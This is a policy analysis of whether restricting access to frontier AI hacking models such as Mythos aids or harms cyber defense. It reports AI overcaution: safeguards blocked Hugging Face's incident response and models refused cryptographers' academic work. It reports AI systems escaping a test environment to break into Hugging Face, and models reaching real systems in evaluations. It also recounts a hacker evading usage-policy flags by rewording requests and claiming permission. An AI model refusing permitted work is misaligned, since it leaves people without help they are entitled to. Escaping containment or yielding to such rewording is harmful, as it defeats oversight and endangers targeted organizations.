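In April 2026 Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Retaining Defensive Advantage in the Age of Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, which argues that AI could help defenders in the long run. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, this depends on technology suppliers using AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout the life of their products. Until then, organizations with poor security will be in more danger, because finding a flaw will take less time, skill and money.

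Horne told a conference in Glasgow on April 22 that AI could be "a net positive for cyber defence", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously* (2026). Horne blamed much of the danger on familiar failings: suppliers that ship code with serious flaws, organizations that patch slowly or incompletely, and old systems that nobody has replaced. In an interview reported by Radio Royal, Horne said the new models were "not finding new attacks" but exposing more vulnerabilities. If so, the usual defenses still work, and repairs made today will still help when attackers have better models.

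Horne's argument supports fast defensive adoption, and restriction only indirectly. The recommended steps are to expose fewer systems to attack, install updates rapidly and watch for intruders. In a letter to the Financial Times, quoted in IT Security Guru's *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026), Horne also pointed businesses to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic security. Organizations would need to do all this even if anyone could buy Mythos. Restriction gives them more time to do so, but it also keeps the best tool from most of them.

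In June, Horne's colleague Paul Chichester argued more directly for adoption. Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"* that British government teams were using frontier models to find flaws that would previously have taken weeks or months to discover. Ferren goes further and wants as many defenders as possible to have these tools, even if some malicious users get them too. People who agree that there is a window can therefore disagree about how many defenders should have access.

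The NCSC has since become less optimistic about the near term. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in September Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. He expected AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defenses struggled to keep up. His forecast is compatible with Horne's long-run hope, but it implies a more dangerous period before then.

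### How a temporary lead could leave a lasting gain

The defensive argument starts with the software that organizations share. A bank, a hospital and a government ministry may all use the same browser and many of the same open-source components. Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), which reproduces a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. Firefox's developers need to write each fix only once to protect everyone who installs the update. The commentary notes that nobody disclosed how severe the flaws were, so the number does not show how much safer the browser became.

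The next premise is that the supply of exploitable flaws is limited. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* seems to assume something like this. It tells organizations to expect a wave of patches that will address "decades of technical debt", meaning problems that built up while people postponed maintenance. The word "debt" implies that it can be paid off, but a large backlog of old flaws does not prove that defenders can clear it.

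Suppose a program contains 100 flaws that a model as strong as Mythos could exploit, and defenders find 80 of them. Attackers later get a similar model and find 20 flaws at random. On average, defenders will already know about 16 of them. Now suppose the program contains 10,000 flaws of this kind. If defenders find 80, that is less than 1% of the total, and attackers who find 20 will most likely find only flaws that nobody has fixed.

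Real searches for flaws are not random. If attackers and defenders use similar models, both will probably find many of the same flaws first, because the same mistakes will be easy for both to spot. This makes the argument more plausible, even for a program with very many flaws. The argument fails if attackers use a different method or a much stronger model.

Restricting access lets defenders use the models to search for flaws before attackers do. The flaws they fix in that time stay fixed after the restriction stops working, so a temporary lead could produce a lasting gain.

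### Lead time and repair time

A simple formula shows how these quantities fit together. It is an illustration, and its inputs are not measurements:

remaining exposure = 1 − f(1 − e^(−L/T))

Remaining exposure is the share of flaws still open to attack when adversaries get a comparable model. Of all the flaws that adversaries could exploit at that point, f is the share that defenders find during their lead. L is the lead time in months, and T is the average number of months from a flaw's discovery until users have installed the fix.

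The formula assumes that defenders find their flaws at the start of the lead and then repair them at a steady rate, so e^(−L/T) is the share of those flaws still unrepaired when the lead ends. If the lead and the average repair time are both six months, this share is about 37%, and defenders have repaired the other 63%. If they found 80% of all flaws, they have repaired 80% of 63%, or about 51% of the total, so the remaining exposure is about 49%.

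| Lead time (L) | Average repair time (T) | Remaining exposure if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 49% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 31% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 31% |

Lead time matters only relative to repair time. Halving the repair time from six months to three does as much good as doubling the lead from six months to twelve. A gatekeeper has little control over how quickly a foreign competitor improves its models, but governments and suppliers can help speed up repairs. In December 2026, after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Patching that fast would shorten the repair time considerably, although someone still has to write and test each fix first.

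The share of flaws that defenders find limits how much a lead can reduce exposure. With f at 0.8, exposure never falls below 20%, however long the lead lasts. If defenders find only 40% of the flaws, a six-month lead with three-month repairs leaves 65% exposure, more than the shortest lead in the table does.

The formula also leaves out several important things:

- **New flaws.** Programmers keep adding them, so the gain from one round of repairs shrinks over time. Suppliers could offset this by scanning new code before release, which is part of what Horne recommends.
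- **Devices that nobody can patch.** If these account for a quarter of the exposure that defenders could otherwise have removed, the 31% in the table rises to 48%.
- **Stolen credentials.** An intruder with a working password may not need a software flaw at all. Martin reports that models from four leading developers reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

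The formula also does not directly predict how many attacks will succeed. An attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws, so cutting exposure from 61% to 31% does not necessarily halve successful break-ins. Some attackers will also strike before the lead ends, since they can learn from the published fixes.

### What a state could gain from exclusive use

The offensive argument depends on fewer people cooperating. An intelligence agency with a model that its rivals lack could search their software for flaws, build exploits overnight and break into more networks than its specialists could manage on their own. Some of the gains would last even after rivals caught up. Stolen documents remain useful after the victim fixes the flaw, and an intruder who has set up another way in can keep access after the original one is closed.

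The ability to disrupt a system is harder to stockpile than stolen information. A state that wants to shut down a power plant during a future crisis needs access to its systems at that moment and, as in Slayton's Stuxnet case, detailed knowledge of how the plant works. A short period of exclusive use is therefore probably worth more for espionage than for sabotage.

Exclusive access matters because the benefit depends on what rivals have. If American and Chinese agencies had the same model, each could steal more from the other, and neither would necessarily come out ahead. An agency that gets the model first can also use it to fix vulnerabilities in its own networks before its rivals find them.

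In the United States, one official oversees both kinds of work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in cyberspace. The committee chairman called this arrangement "dual hatted" at General Joshua Rudd's nomination hearing (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 119-280*). The NSA was using Mythos by April. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect banks and power plants, did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

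Anthropic had briefed CISA on Mythos, and journalists reported only that the NSA used the model to test and scan its own systems. These facts don't show that the government used Mythos to attack anyone, but a foreign government would have little reason to assume that the NSA would limit itself to those uses.

Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to create and sustain "cyber overmatch" and calls for faster development of both offensive and defensive AI. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and defense contractor, stands to gain from such a program. The paper's findings weaken the case for exclusive access, because it reports that Chinese models already have meaningful offensive capabilities. It also says that the danger comes increasingly from the whole system, including the tools around the model and how independently it can act. A rival with a weaker model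 could make up some of the difference with better tools.

### Senator Warner and the NSA test

The most dramatic evidence for the offensive argument comes from Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026, he said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Rudd. *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press report published by SecurityWeek, quotes the remark.

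Warner was repeating what someone else had said, in a setting that offered little chance to check it. The official page for the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a technology trade association, two think tanks and the research institute AI Now, but none from the NSA or Anthropic. Warner also had a reason to choose a striking example, because he was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. But he was in a position to know, because Rudd had briefed him and the Senate Intelligence Committee's chairman, Tom Cotton, on Mythos, according to Government Executive (2026).

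A US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press gave a more limited account. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together under Project Glasswing, and that it had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

Finding a weakness in a system is different from breaking into it. Senator Warner's wording also changed. In April, Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* quoted him as saying the tool could break into almost any of the country's most secure systems. By June, he was saying that it had done so.

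The claim spread widely after Shashank Joshi quoted it in the Economist, and some social media users turned it into a report that an AI had hacked the NSA. Joshi responded that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The test was an authorized exercise on the government's own networks.

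More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government that month that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right, the NSA might have obtained similar results with a model already available to others. Without a comparison to such a model, the test cannot show how much an exclusive model adds.

The safest conclusion is that Mythos quickly found real flaws in some very well-protected systems. Judging what it could do to a foreign government would require knowing whether the test began inside the networks, how much the human testers helped, and whether anyone was trying to stop them. The starting point matters especially because agencies keep classified networks apart from the public internet. MeriTalk reported that Nick Polk, a White House budget office official responsible for federal cybersecurity, said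 in May that an attacker first has to get into the network.

The test also shows a limit of the defensive argument. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) describes how AI can speed up the search for flaws in old and custom-built systems that are hard to modernize. A fix for custom software protects only its owner, unlike a fix for Firefox. The firm's advisers recommend dividing and isolating such networks and improving intruder detection while organizations plan longer-term upgrades.

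### Keeping flaws or fixing them

Early access is valuable under both the defensive and offensive arguments, but they imply opposite uses for the flaws found with it. A spy agency that wants to use a zero-day has to keep it secret from the software's maker, while a defender has to report it, so the same flaw cannot serve both purposes for long.

The NSA's reported tests of Mythos on Microsoft products are a good example. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* reports that the model's speed and efficiency impressed the agency, but that officials did not say what flaws it had found or whether the NSA already knew of them. Foreign ministries and American hospitals both use Microsoft software. Telling Microsoft about a flaw may cause the NSA to lose access to a ministry's systems, but keeping it secret leaves hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it.

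In the formula, keeping a flaw secret has the same effect as never finding it. If an agency withholds one in ten of the flaws that defenders would otherwise have repaired, the effective value of f falls from 0.80 to 0.72. With a six-month lead and three-month repairs, the remaining exposure then rises from 31% to 38%.

The spread of capable models makes keeping a flaw secret less attractive, because a rival with a comparable model may find it too. An agency that uses a flaw for a few months and reports it before the lead ends may leave too little time for repairs. If the lead and the average repair time are both six months, under the formula's assumptions even a flaw reported on the first day has more than a one-in-three chance of being unrepaired when the lead ends, and each month of secrecy raises that chance.

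Fixing flaws can make attacks harder everywhere without making the United States stronger relative to China, since a Firefox update also protects Chinese officials who use Firefox. Fixes help most where a country and its allies depend heavily on the repaired systems. Ferren gives the example of Japan, where American military bases rely on local power, water and communications.

Private companies make it harder for a government to settle the conflict in favor of offense. Apple, Google and Microsoft had their own access through Glasswing and would want to fix the flaws in their products, whatever an intelligence agency preferred. The more defenders search with Mythos, the fewer flaws remain for spying. A government seeking the greatest offensive benefit would therefore want a much smaller program than Glasswing.

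### What has to be true for the case to succeed

This case depends on American models actually being ahead. Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones. With f at 0.8 and six-month repairs, a three-month lead would leave 69% exposure and an eight-month lead 41%. An article in Just Security points out that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly through distillation (training their own models on the American models' answers). It concludes that restriction may slow the spread of Mythos-level capabilities but will not prevent it.

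Controlling access can decide the balance only if few adversaries use the restricted model in the meantime. At least one unauthorized group got into Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to the same article. The defensive route can still work despite some leaks if defenders use the model far more than intruders do. Exclusive offensive use is more fragile, because a single leak to a rival intelligence service could end it.

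Repairs also have to be fast, which depends on many people outside the access programs. IAPS's *After Mythos* argues that limiting access gives defenders an advantage only if government agencies also share information well enough for timely patching. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for software users to strengthen their defenses within months, with the government helping to decide which flaws to patch first. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, call the companies' programs important but limited in scope and want the government to expand them. Ferren warns that AI developers preparing to go public may find it harder to justify subsidizing other organizations' security, and proposes that the government pay where they will not.

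## The case that restriction fails or backfires

Critics of restriction make three arguments. The first is that restriction is futile because attackers will get the capability anyway. The second is that it keeps the tools from defenders, who would gain more from them than attackers would. The third is that the danger was exaggerated from the start.

People often argue both that restricting a model fails because similar models are available and that it hurts defenders, but these arguments do not fit together easily. In June 2026, after a US government order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos organized the open letter that called such models "not uniquely good". SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the 126 signatories listed several models with similar abilities, including GPT-5.5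 and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. They also argued that the shutdown hurt defenders. But if the alternatives are nearly as good, defenders can use them too and lose little. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other".

Edgard Capdevielle, the head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers. For example, a criminal denied access to a restricted model can switch to a Chinese one the same day, whereas a ministry's own rules may forbid it to do so.

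### Futility

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a newsletter on cybersecurity policy, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, by putting less effort into export bans and mandatory guardrails and more into securing their own and private companies' systems.

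Uren's evidence includes Kimi 2.5, an earlier open-weight model in the same Chinese series. It came out in late January 2026, about two months after Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. Independent evaluators found it competitive with both on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, the skills for which Anthropic restricted Mythos. The comparison therefore shows that open models were close behind on routine work, but it provides less evidence about the restricted skills.

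Uren also describes a man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS obtained a copy of his working files from a server he had taken over. His instructions were often vague, but the models worked out which services were exposed, wrote exploit code and collected the data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and said he had permission. Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on the user's own machine.

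The case is better evidence that filters are weak than that restriction is futile, since neither company had vetted this user for security work. Uren concludes that only the user's intent separates legitimate testing from crime. Programs that approve people instead of requests are based on the same reasoning.

A test by Aisle, a startup that repairs software vulnerabilities, suggests that even small models can find some of the flaws that made Mythos famous. *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New*, a paper from the Washington think tank R Street, reports that Aisle gave eight open-weight models the relevant code from FreeBSD, an operating system in which Mythos had found a prominent flaw. All eight detected it. One of them cost $0.11 per million tokens, compared with $25 to $125 for Mythos Preview. Another reconstructed the core of the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

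However, Aisle had already chosen the right code, which is much of the work of finding a flaw. An attacker could avoid having to choose by splitting a program into pieces and having a cheap model check each one, but too many false alarms would make this impractical. If a program has 10,000 functions, one of them has a serious flaw, and the model wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the attacker has about 500 false leads to eliminate. CSIS and Epoch AI both consider telling real flaws from false alarms an important advantage of stronger models.

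Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, go further and argue that denying rivals a technology can speed up their progress. They call US controls on AI chips a cautionary tale because, after three years of tightening, the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, and Chinese companies had learned to build cheaper models and give them away. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

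These figures do not show that the controls caused the narrowing. Chinese companies had good reasons to build strong models anyway, and nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited American chips. Usage on OpenRouter also reflects price as much as ability. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe the Chinese company Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2, a day after the June order, as part of the market's response. But a company can't train such a model in a day, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. Graylin and Rosenwasser do accept that a Mythos-class model whose guardrails failed could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure.

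A temporary delay can also be worth having. Under the formula in the previous section, a three-month lead still removes about 31% of the exposure if repairs take six months and defenders find most of the flaws. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox's developer, Mozilla, condemns the June shutdown but accepts that such a control provides "friction and time, which is worth something".

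Uren makes a similar point about criminals elsewhere in the same newsletter. Police disrupted the Bumblebee malware network in May 2024, and it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Uren still thinks the takedowns are worthwhile, because criminals have to spend time and money rebuilding and become more suspicious of one another. He compares the work to mowing a lawn. By that standard, restricting a model for three to six months could be worthwhile too. Unlike a police takedown, though, restricting a model has a downside for defenders, because many of them can't use it either. The futility argument is therefore persuasive only if that downside is large.

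### Misallocation

Joshua Saxe has made the fullest case that restriction does serious harm. He founded the team at Meta that tested models for hacking abilities and has since co-founded a security company. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) starts from the fact that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it.

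Saxe then argues that defenders gain more from a better tool than skilled attackers do. A skilled team can already break into nearly any organization, as companies discover when they hire people to test their defenses, so a better tool adds little. Defenders have been losing for years and have good reason to adopt something new. Attackers also have reason to avoid closed models, because the providers can watch them and cut them off. Restricting a closed model would therefore mostly hinder defenders.

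Saxe also argues, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, that a shortage of zero-days was not holding attackers back. If it had been, AI tools should have ended the shortage and caused a surge in break-ins, but he had seen no surge as of June. Although many intrusions go unnoticed, he reasoned that a large increase would still have been visible.

If most attackers rely on stolen passwords and known flaws, Mythos is also less valuable to defenders, because finding unknown flaws protects against the smaller part of the threat. Saxe's list of problems to fix includes exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor login and outdated software. Saxe would use AI to fix them faster, but an organization can start on all of them without Mythos.

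The best example of misallocation came in July, when safeguards hampered a company investigating an attack on itself. Models that OpenAI was training escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, as Saxe recounts in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the intrusion with Anthropic's models, including Fable, but the safeguards blocked them, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. They used GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis's *Cybersecurity*.

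Vetting can prevent this, but only for organizations that apply before they need access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and even that is a long time for a company with an intruder in its network.

Like Saxe, Ferren prefers wide access. He bases this on the record of open-source software and of bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Both expose weaknesses to everyone, including attackers, and have made software safer. But Ferren also calls programs like Glasswing "a strong start" and supports targeted limits on China, including tighter controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation. He objects to sudden, unexplained restrictions and to programs that stay small.

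Saxe also accepts some gatekeeping. He wants the best closed models to be widely available "with monitoring, abuse detection, and rapid response", which only a provider that controls the servers can offer. On closed models, both men are therefore closer to OpenAI's Trusted Access than to having no restrictions. Saxe goes further on open-weight models and wants American companies to release stronger ones even though attackers would benefit. He thinks it is more dangerous for democracies to run their infrastructure on models under Beijing's indirect control.

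Saxe's case is weakest when applied to unskilled attackers. The man in Addis Ababa used two monitored services for more than 1,000 sessions. He lacked the expertise to manage without them and the caution to hide. CFR's *Scaling Intelligence* describes the general problem: a motivated individual with a frontier model can now do what once required an intelligence service. People who previously could not break in anywhere far outnumber the skilled teams.

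Defenders also gain less from their numbers than Saxe suggests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that attackers can reuse an exploit indefinitely, while defenders have to cover everything. If a thousand hospitals each defend their own network, an attacker can try one exploit on all of them and will get into those that have not installed the fix.

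By September, Saxe had accepted part of this. He told ChinaTalk that countries with weaker hacking programs, and perhaps groups with none, might gain more from AI than the leading powers because they lack trained operators. A regional hospital network, he said, might have one IT worker and a colleague who had learned some security. He added that criminal groups adopt new technology at their own pace, so great damage could still come even though it had not so far. This weakens his June argument, which relied on the absence of a surge.

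Saxe still argued that releasing Mythos and GPT-5.6 sooner would have done more good than harm. Defenders had been fixing tens of thousands of flaws with AI, while attackers still relied mostly on tricking people and on known bugs. He gave the example of Google, which had found and fixed thousands of bugs (in Chrome, he thought). This is good evidence about organizations with large engineering teams, but a hospital with two IT workers benefits only when its suppliers fix their software and it installs the updates.

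Some companies that sell the models acknowledge the gap. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organizations warned that defenders had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* reports that they asked for a coordinated government effort to fund defenses for hospitals and water plants that cannot afford their own. Many of the signatories would profit from such spending, but wide release does favor attackers in one respect, since a criminal can use a new model at once while a water plant without security staff cannot use it until someone pays for help.

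### Exaggeration

James Lewis, who studies technology policy at CEPA, argued in July that officials had overstated the danger. Much commercial software has had exploitable flaws for decades, and people have used automated tools to find them for years. Lewis accepts that Mythos may do in hours what other tools do in weeks, but sees it as the latest and "perhaps noisiest" of these tools. At least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States, and China has announced two or three programs that find flaws with similar results. Export controls on missiles or chemical weapons rest on real examples of harm, and Lewis sees no such examples for AI.

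Lewis also suspects Anthropic of using warnings as publicity, although he says its leaders may believe them. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility that Anthropic published claims about a model that was not ready to build excitement before a stock market listing. The essay responds to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who took the decision to restrict access seriously partly because he thought Anthropic was giving up an enormous amount of revenue. A shortage of computing power would be another ordinary reason to keep the list of customers short, because Mythos Preview was expensive to run.

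Later events count against part of this argument. In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic sold Fable 5, the filtered version of Mythos 5, to the general public. By then the company evidently had a working model of this class and enough computing power to offer it widely, though it may have lacked one or both in April. The restriction could also have been both sincere and good for business, so evidence about motives does not settle how dangerous the model was.

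Independent tests are more useful. AISI's simulated network attack and the academics' check of the ExploitBench results rule out the idea that the capability was only marketing, but they give much less support to the claim that it was unique. Krikorian notes that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulation in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, a difference of one could easily be chance. Masnick, who writes about technology policy at Techdirt, reached a similar middle position after people in the industry told him that the tool was good and useful but "not magical".

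The tests cannot provide the examples of actual harm that Lewis demands, because AISI's network had no human defenders. But waiting for such examples would defeat the purpose of a restriction meant to prevent harm. Lewis's comparison with other countries also leaves out criminals. A hospital that four foreign intelligence services could already break into would be at greater risk if criminals, its most likely attackers, gained the same ability.

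### The encryption precedent

Critics often argue from history. Saxe cites earlier scares over fuzzers and over Metasploit and Kali Linux, two free collections of hacking tools, and says that those who expected defenders to benefit were right each time. In *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, Maier (2026) describes how two researchers in April 1995 released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network and listed its known weaknesses. The press treated it as the end of the online world. Within weeks people had obtained more than 10,000 copies, and the internet survived. But SATAN reported weaknesses that specialists already knew about, while Mythos finds new ones and writes the code to exploit them.

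The most commonly cited precedent is the US government's control of encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies feared losing access to foreign communications, and the government treated strong encryption as a weapon that companies could not export without a license. Companies often shipped weaker versions abroad, with keys only 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

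In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) says that US export controls on encryption bound only American sellers and their foreign customers, because strong encryption was already available abroad. Weeraman recalls buying a copy of the OpenBSD operating system from Sri Lanka 25 years ago. It came with a T-shirt printed with the full source code of an encryption program written in Germany. US law would have classed the program as a weapon if it had been written in the United States. The US government eased the controls in 1999.

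Supporters of openness sometimes overstate the economic damage done by the encryption controls. The cr.yp.to blog (2024) examines a talk that linked the later growth of online shopping to the 1999 change in encryption rules. It finds that the talk offers no evidence of how much of Amazon's growth came from that change and how much from low prices and fast delivery. The controls clearly failed to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but it is harder to say how much they damaged the economy.

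### The Wassenaar precedent

The later controls on hacking tools are a closer match in subject. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to their list of controlled items. France and Britain had proposed the controls because of human rights concerns, according to comments filed by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and other organizations (EFF, 2015). The aim was to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that would use it against their own citizens.

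In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, a draft rule to apply the controls. It covered products "specially designed" to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software. In most cases an American would have needed a license to share that know-how with a foreigner, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*.

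Randy Wheeler, the bureau's director, told reporters that the rule did not cover finding and studying vulnerabilities. It did cover developing and testing an exploit, Threatpost reported. Security researchers replied that they often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. EFF said that the only difference between an academic's proof and a zero-day for sale was "the existence of a price tag". Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that its attempt to clarify the rule had neither narrowed it nor made it less ambiguous. Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber-surveillance export control reform in the United States* recounts that other commenters imagined a researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and has to wait before acting on it.

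More than 100 members of Congress asked the White House to intervene. In early 2016, according to SC Magazine's *Unsuitable addendum*, the Obama administration agreed to renegotiate the Wassenaar controls after critics argued that they would hurt researchers more than criminals, who would ignore them. In 2017 the Wassenaar countries added exemptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks.

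Some of the same people are involved in the current dispute. In 2015 Katie Moussouris, then at the bug bounty company HackerOne, told The Christian Science Monitor that the rule's drafters did not seem to understand how researchers work. In June 2026 she signed Stamos's letter, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Anthropic's current tiers also resemble Wheeler's distinction, because they allow only more closely vetted users to write exploits.

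The Wassenaar case, though, is weaker evidence than people make it sound. The United States withdrew the 2015 rule before applying it, so the objections are experts' predictions rather than measurements of harm. The rule would also have limited what researchers could tell one another, whereas a researcher without access to Mythos can still write an exploit and send it to a colleague abroad.

### Where the analogies break

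Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, observes that controls on digital goods have fared far worse than controls on physical ones. R Street's explanation is that export controls need a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can count missiles in a warehouse, but a cloud service has no comparable place to inspect. Foreign users can hide their location, and an American can forward an AI model's answers to anyone.

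This explains why Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, but it goes too far. A hosted model does have a chokepoint, the provider's servers, and Anthropic used it to cut off every user within hours of receiving the June order. Nobody could have cut off access to the code on Weeraman's T-shirt. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* draws the same contrast between advanced models and software that people can download and copy.

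The US military's old policy on GPS may be a better comparison, and *GPS and the Limits of Control* (Kaplan, 2026) draws lessons for AI from it. Until 2000, the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than its own. It could do this because it ran the satellites, much as an AI company runs its servers. But civilians learned to correct much of the error with ground stations at known locations.

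The encryption analogy therefore fails for a particular hosted model but works better for the capability itself. Once another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar strength, people can copy it as freely as they copied encryption code. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help at that stage, but only at the right chokepoints. Users of a restricted model can also pass on the exploits and fixes it produces, since these are ordinary files.

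Restriction can also do more damage than the encryption controls of the 1990s did. An American cryptographer who could not export a program then could still write it, but a researcher who depends on a hosted model may be unable to work at all if the provider withholds it, until an open-weight model is good enough. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had found weaknesses in encryption now in use. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NSA had asked the companies to pause such research and confine it to small teams that cooperate with the agency. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, considers the safety concerns legitimate but says that models are already refusing to help his colleagues with academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*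 (Castro, 2026) warns that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed to attack.

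## The objection to who decides, and the states left outside

A third group of critics accepts that control over access is powerful but objects to who holds it. A few American companies and federal agencies decide which hospitals, banks and governments may use the strongest security models. Most of the people affected cannot vote for the officials or replace the executives who make these decisions.

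### Concentrated power and accountability

*We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington foreign-policy think tank, argues that each new restriction gives more power to the developers of closed models and to the US government, and leaves users with less choice and less information. For example, when Fable 5's safeguards flagged a request, the service passed it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. But when the safeguards flagged possible distillation, the service switched models without telling the user. AI researchers protested, and two days after Fable 5's release Anthropic apologized and made those switches visible too.

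Governments can also use safety measures to discipline companies. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's models soon after a public clash with the company over military use of Claude. Outsiders could not tell whether the clash caused the restriction, because the government kept its letter private and people learned its scope and reasons mostly secondhand, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described similar confusion about the "trusted partner" program, which lets selected companies use the most advanced models before the public can.

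One reply is that somebody has to decide who gets access. A hosted model always has an operator, and if the operator admits everyone, it has still made a decision for the people an attacker might harm. The developer is an obvious candidate because it is the first to learn what the model can do. Anthropic's staff had measured Mythos Preview's abilities before almost anyone else knew the model existed. The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but fears that less scrupulous companies will use the precedent to control who gets AI and what answers it gives.

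This reply shows that there must be a gatekeeper, but not that the developer should be the only one. A company can know what its model can do without knowing whether a Portuguese water utility needs it more than an American bank does, and the company profits from the customers it approves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told G7 leaders in June that society should shape the technology, "not just … the companies building the most capable systems", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*.

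The Stimson Center also expects an open model with Mythos's abilities within about a year. If so, the gatekeepers' power over any one model is brief, and they remain powerful only because each stronger model gives them something new to withhold.

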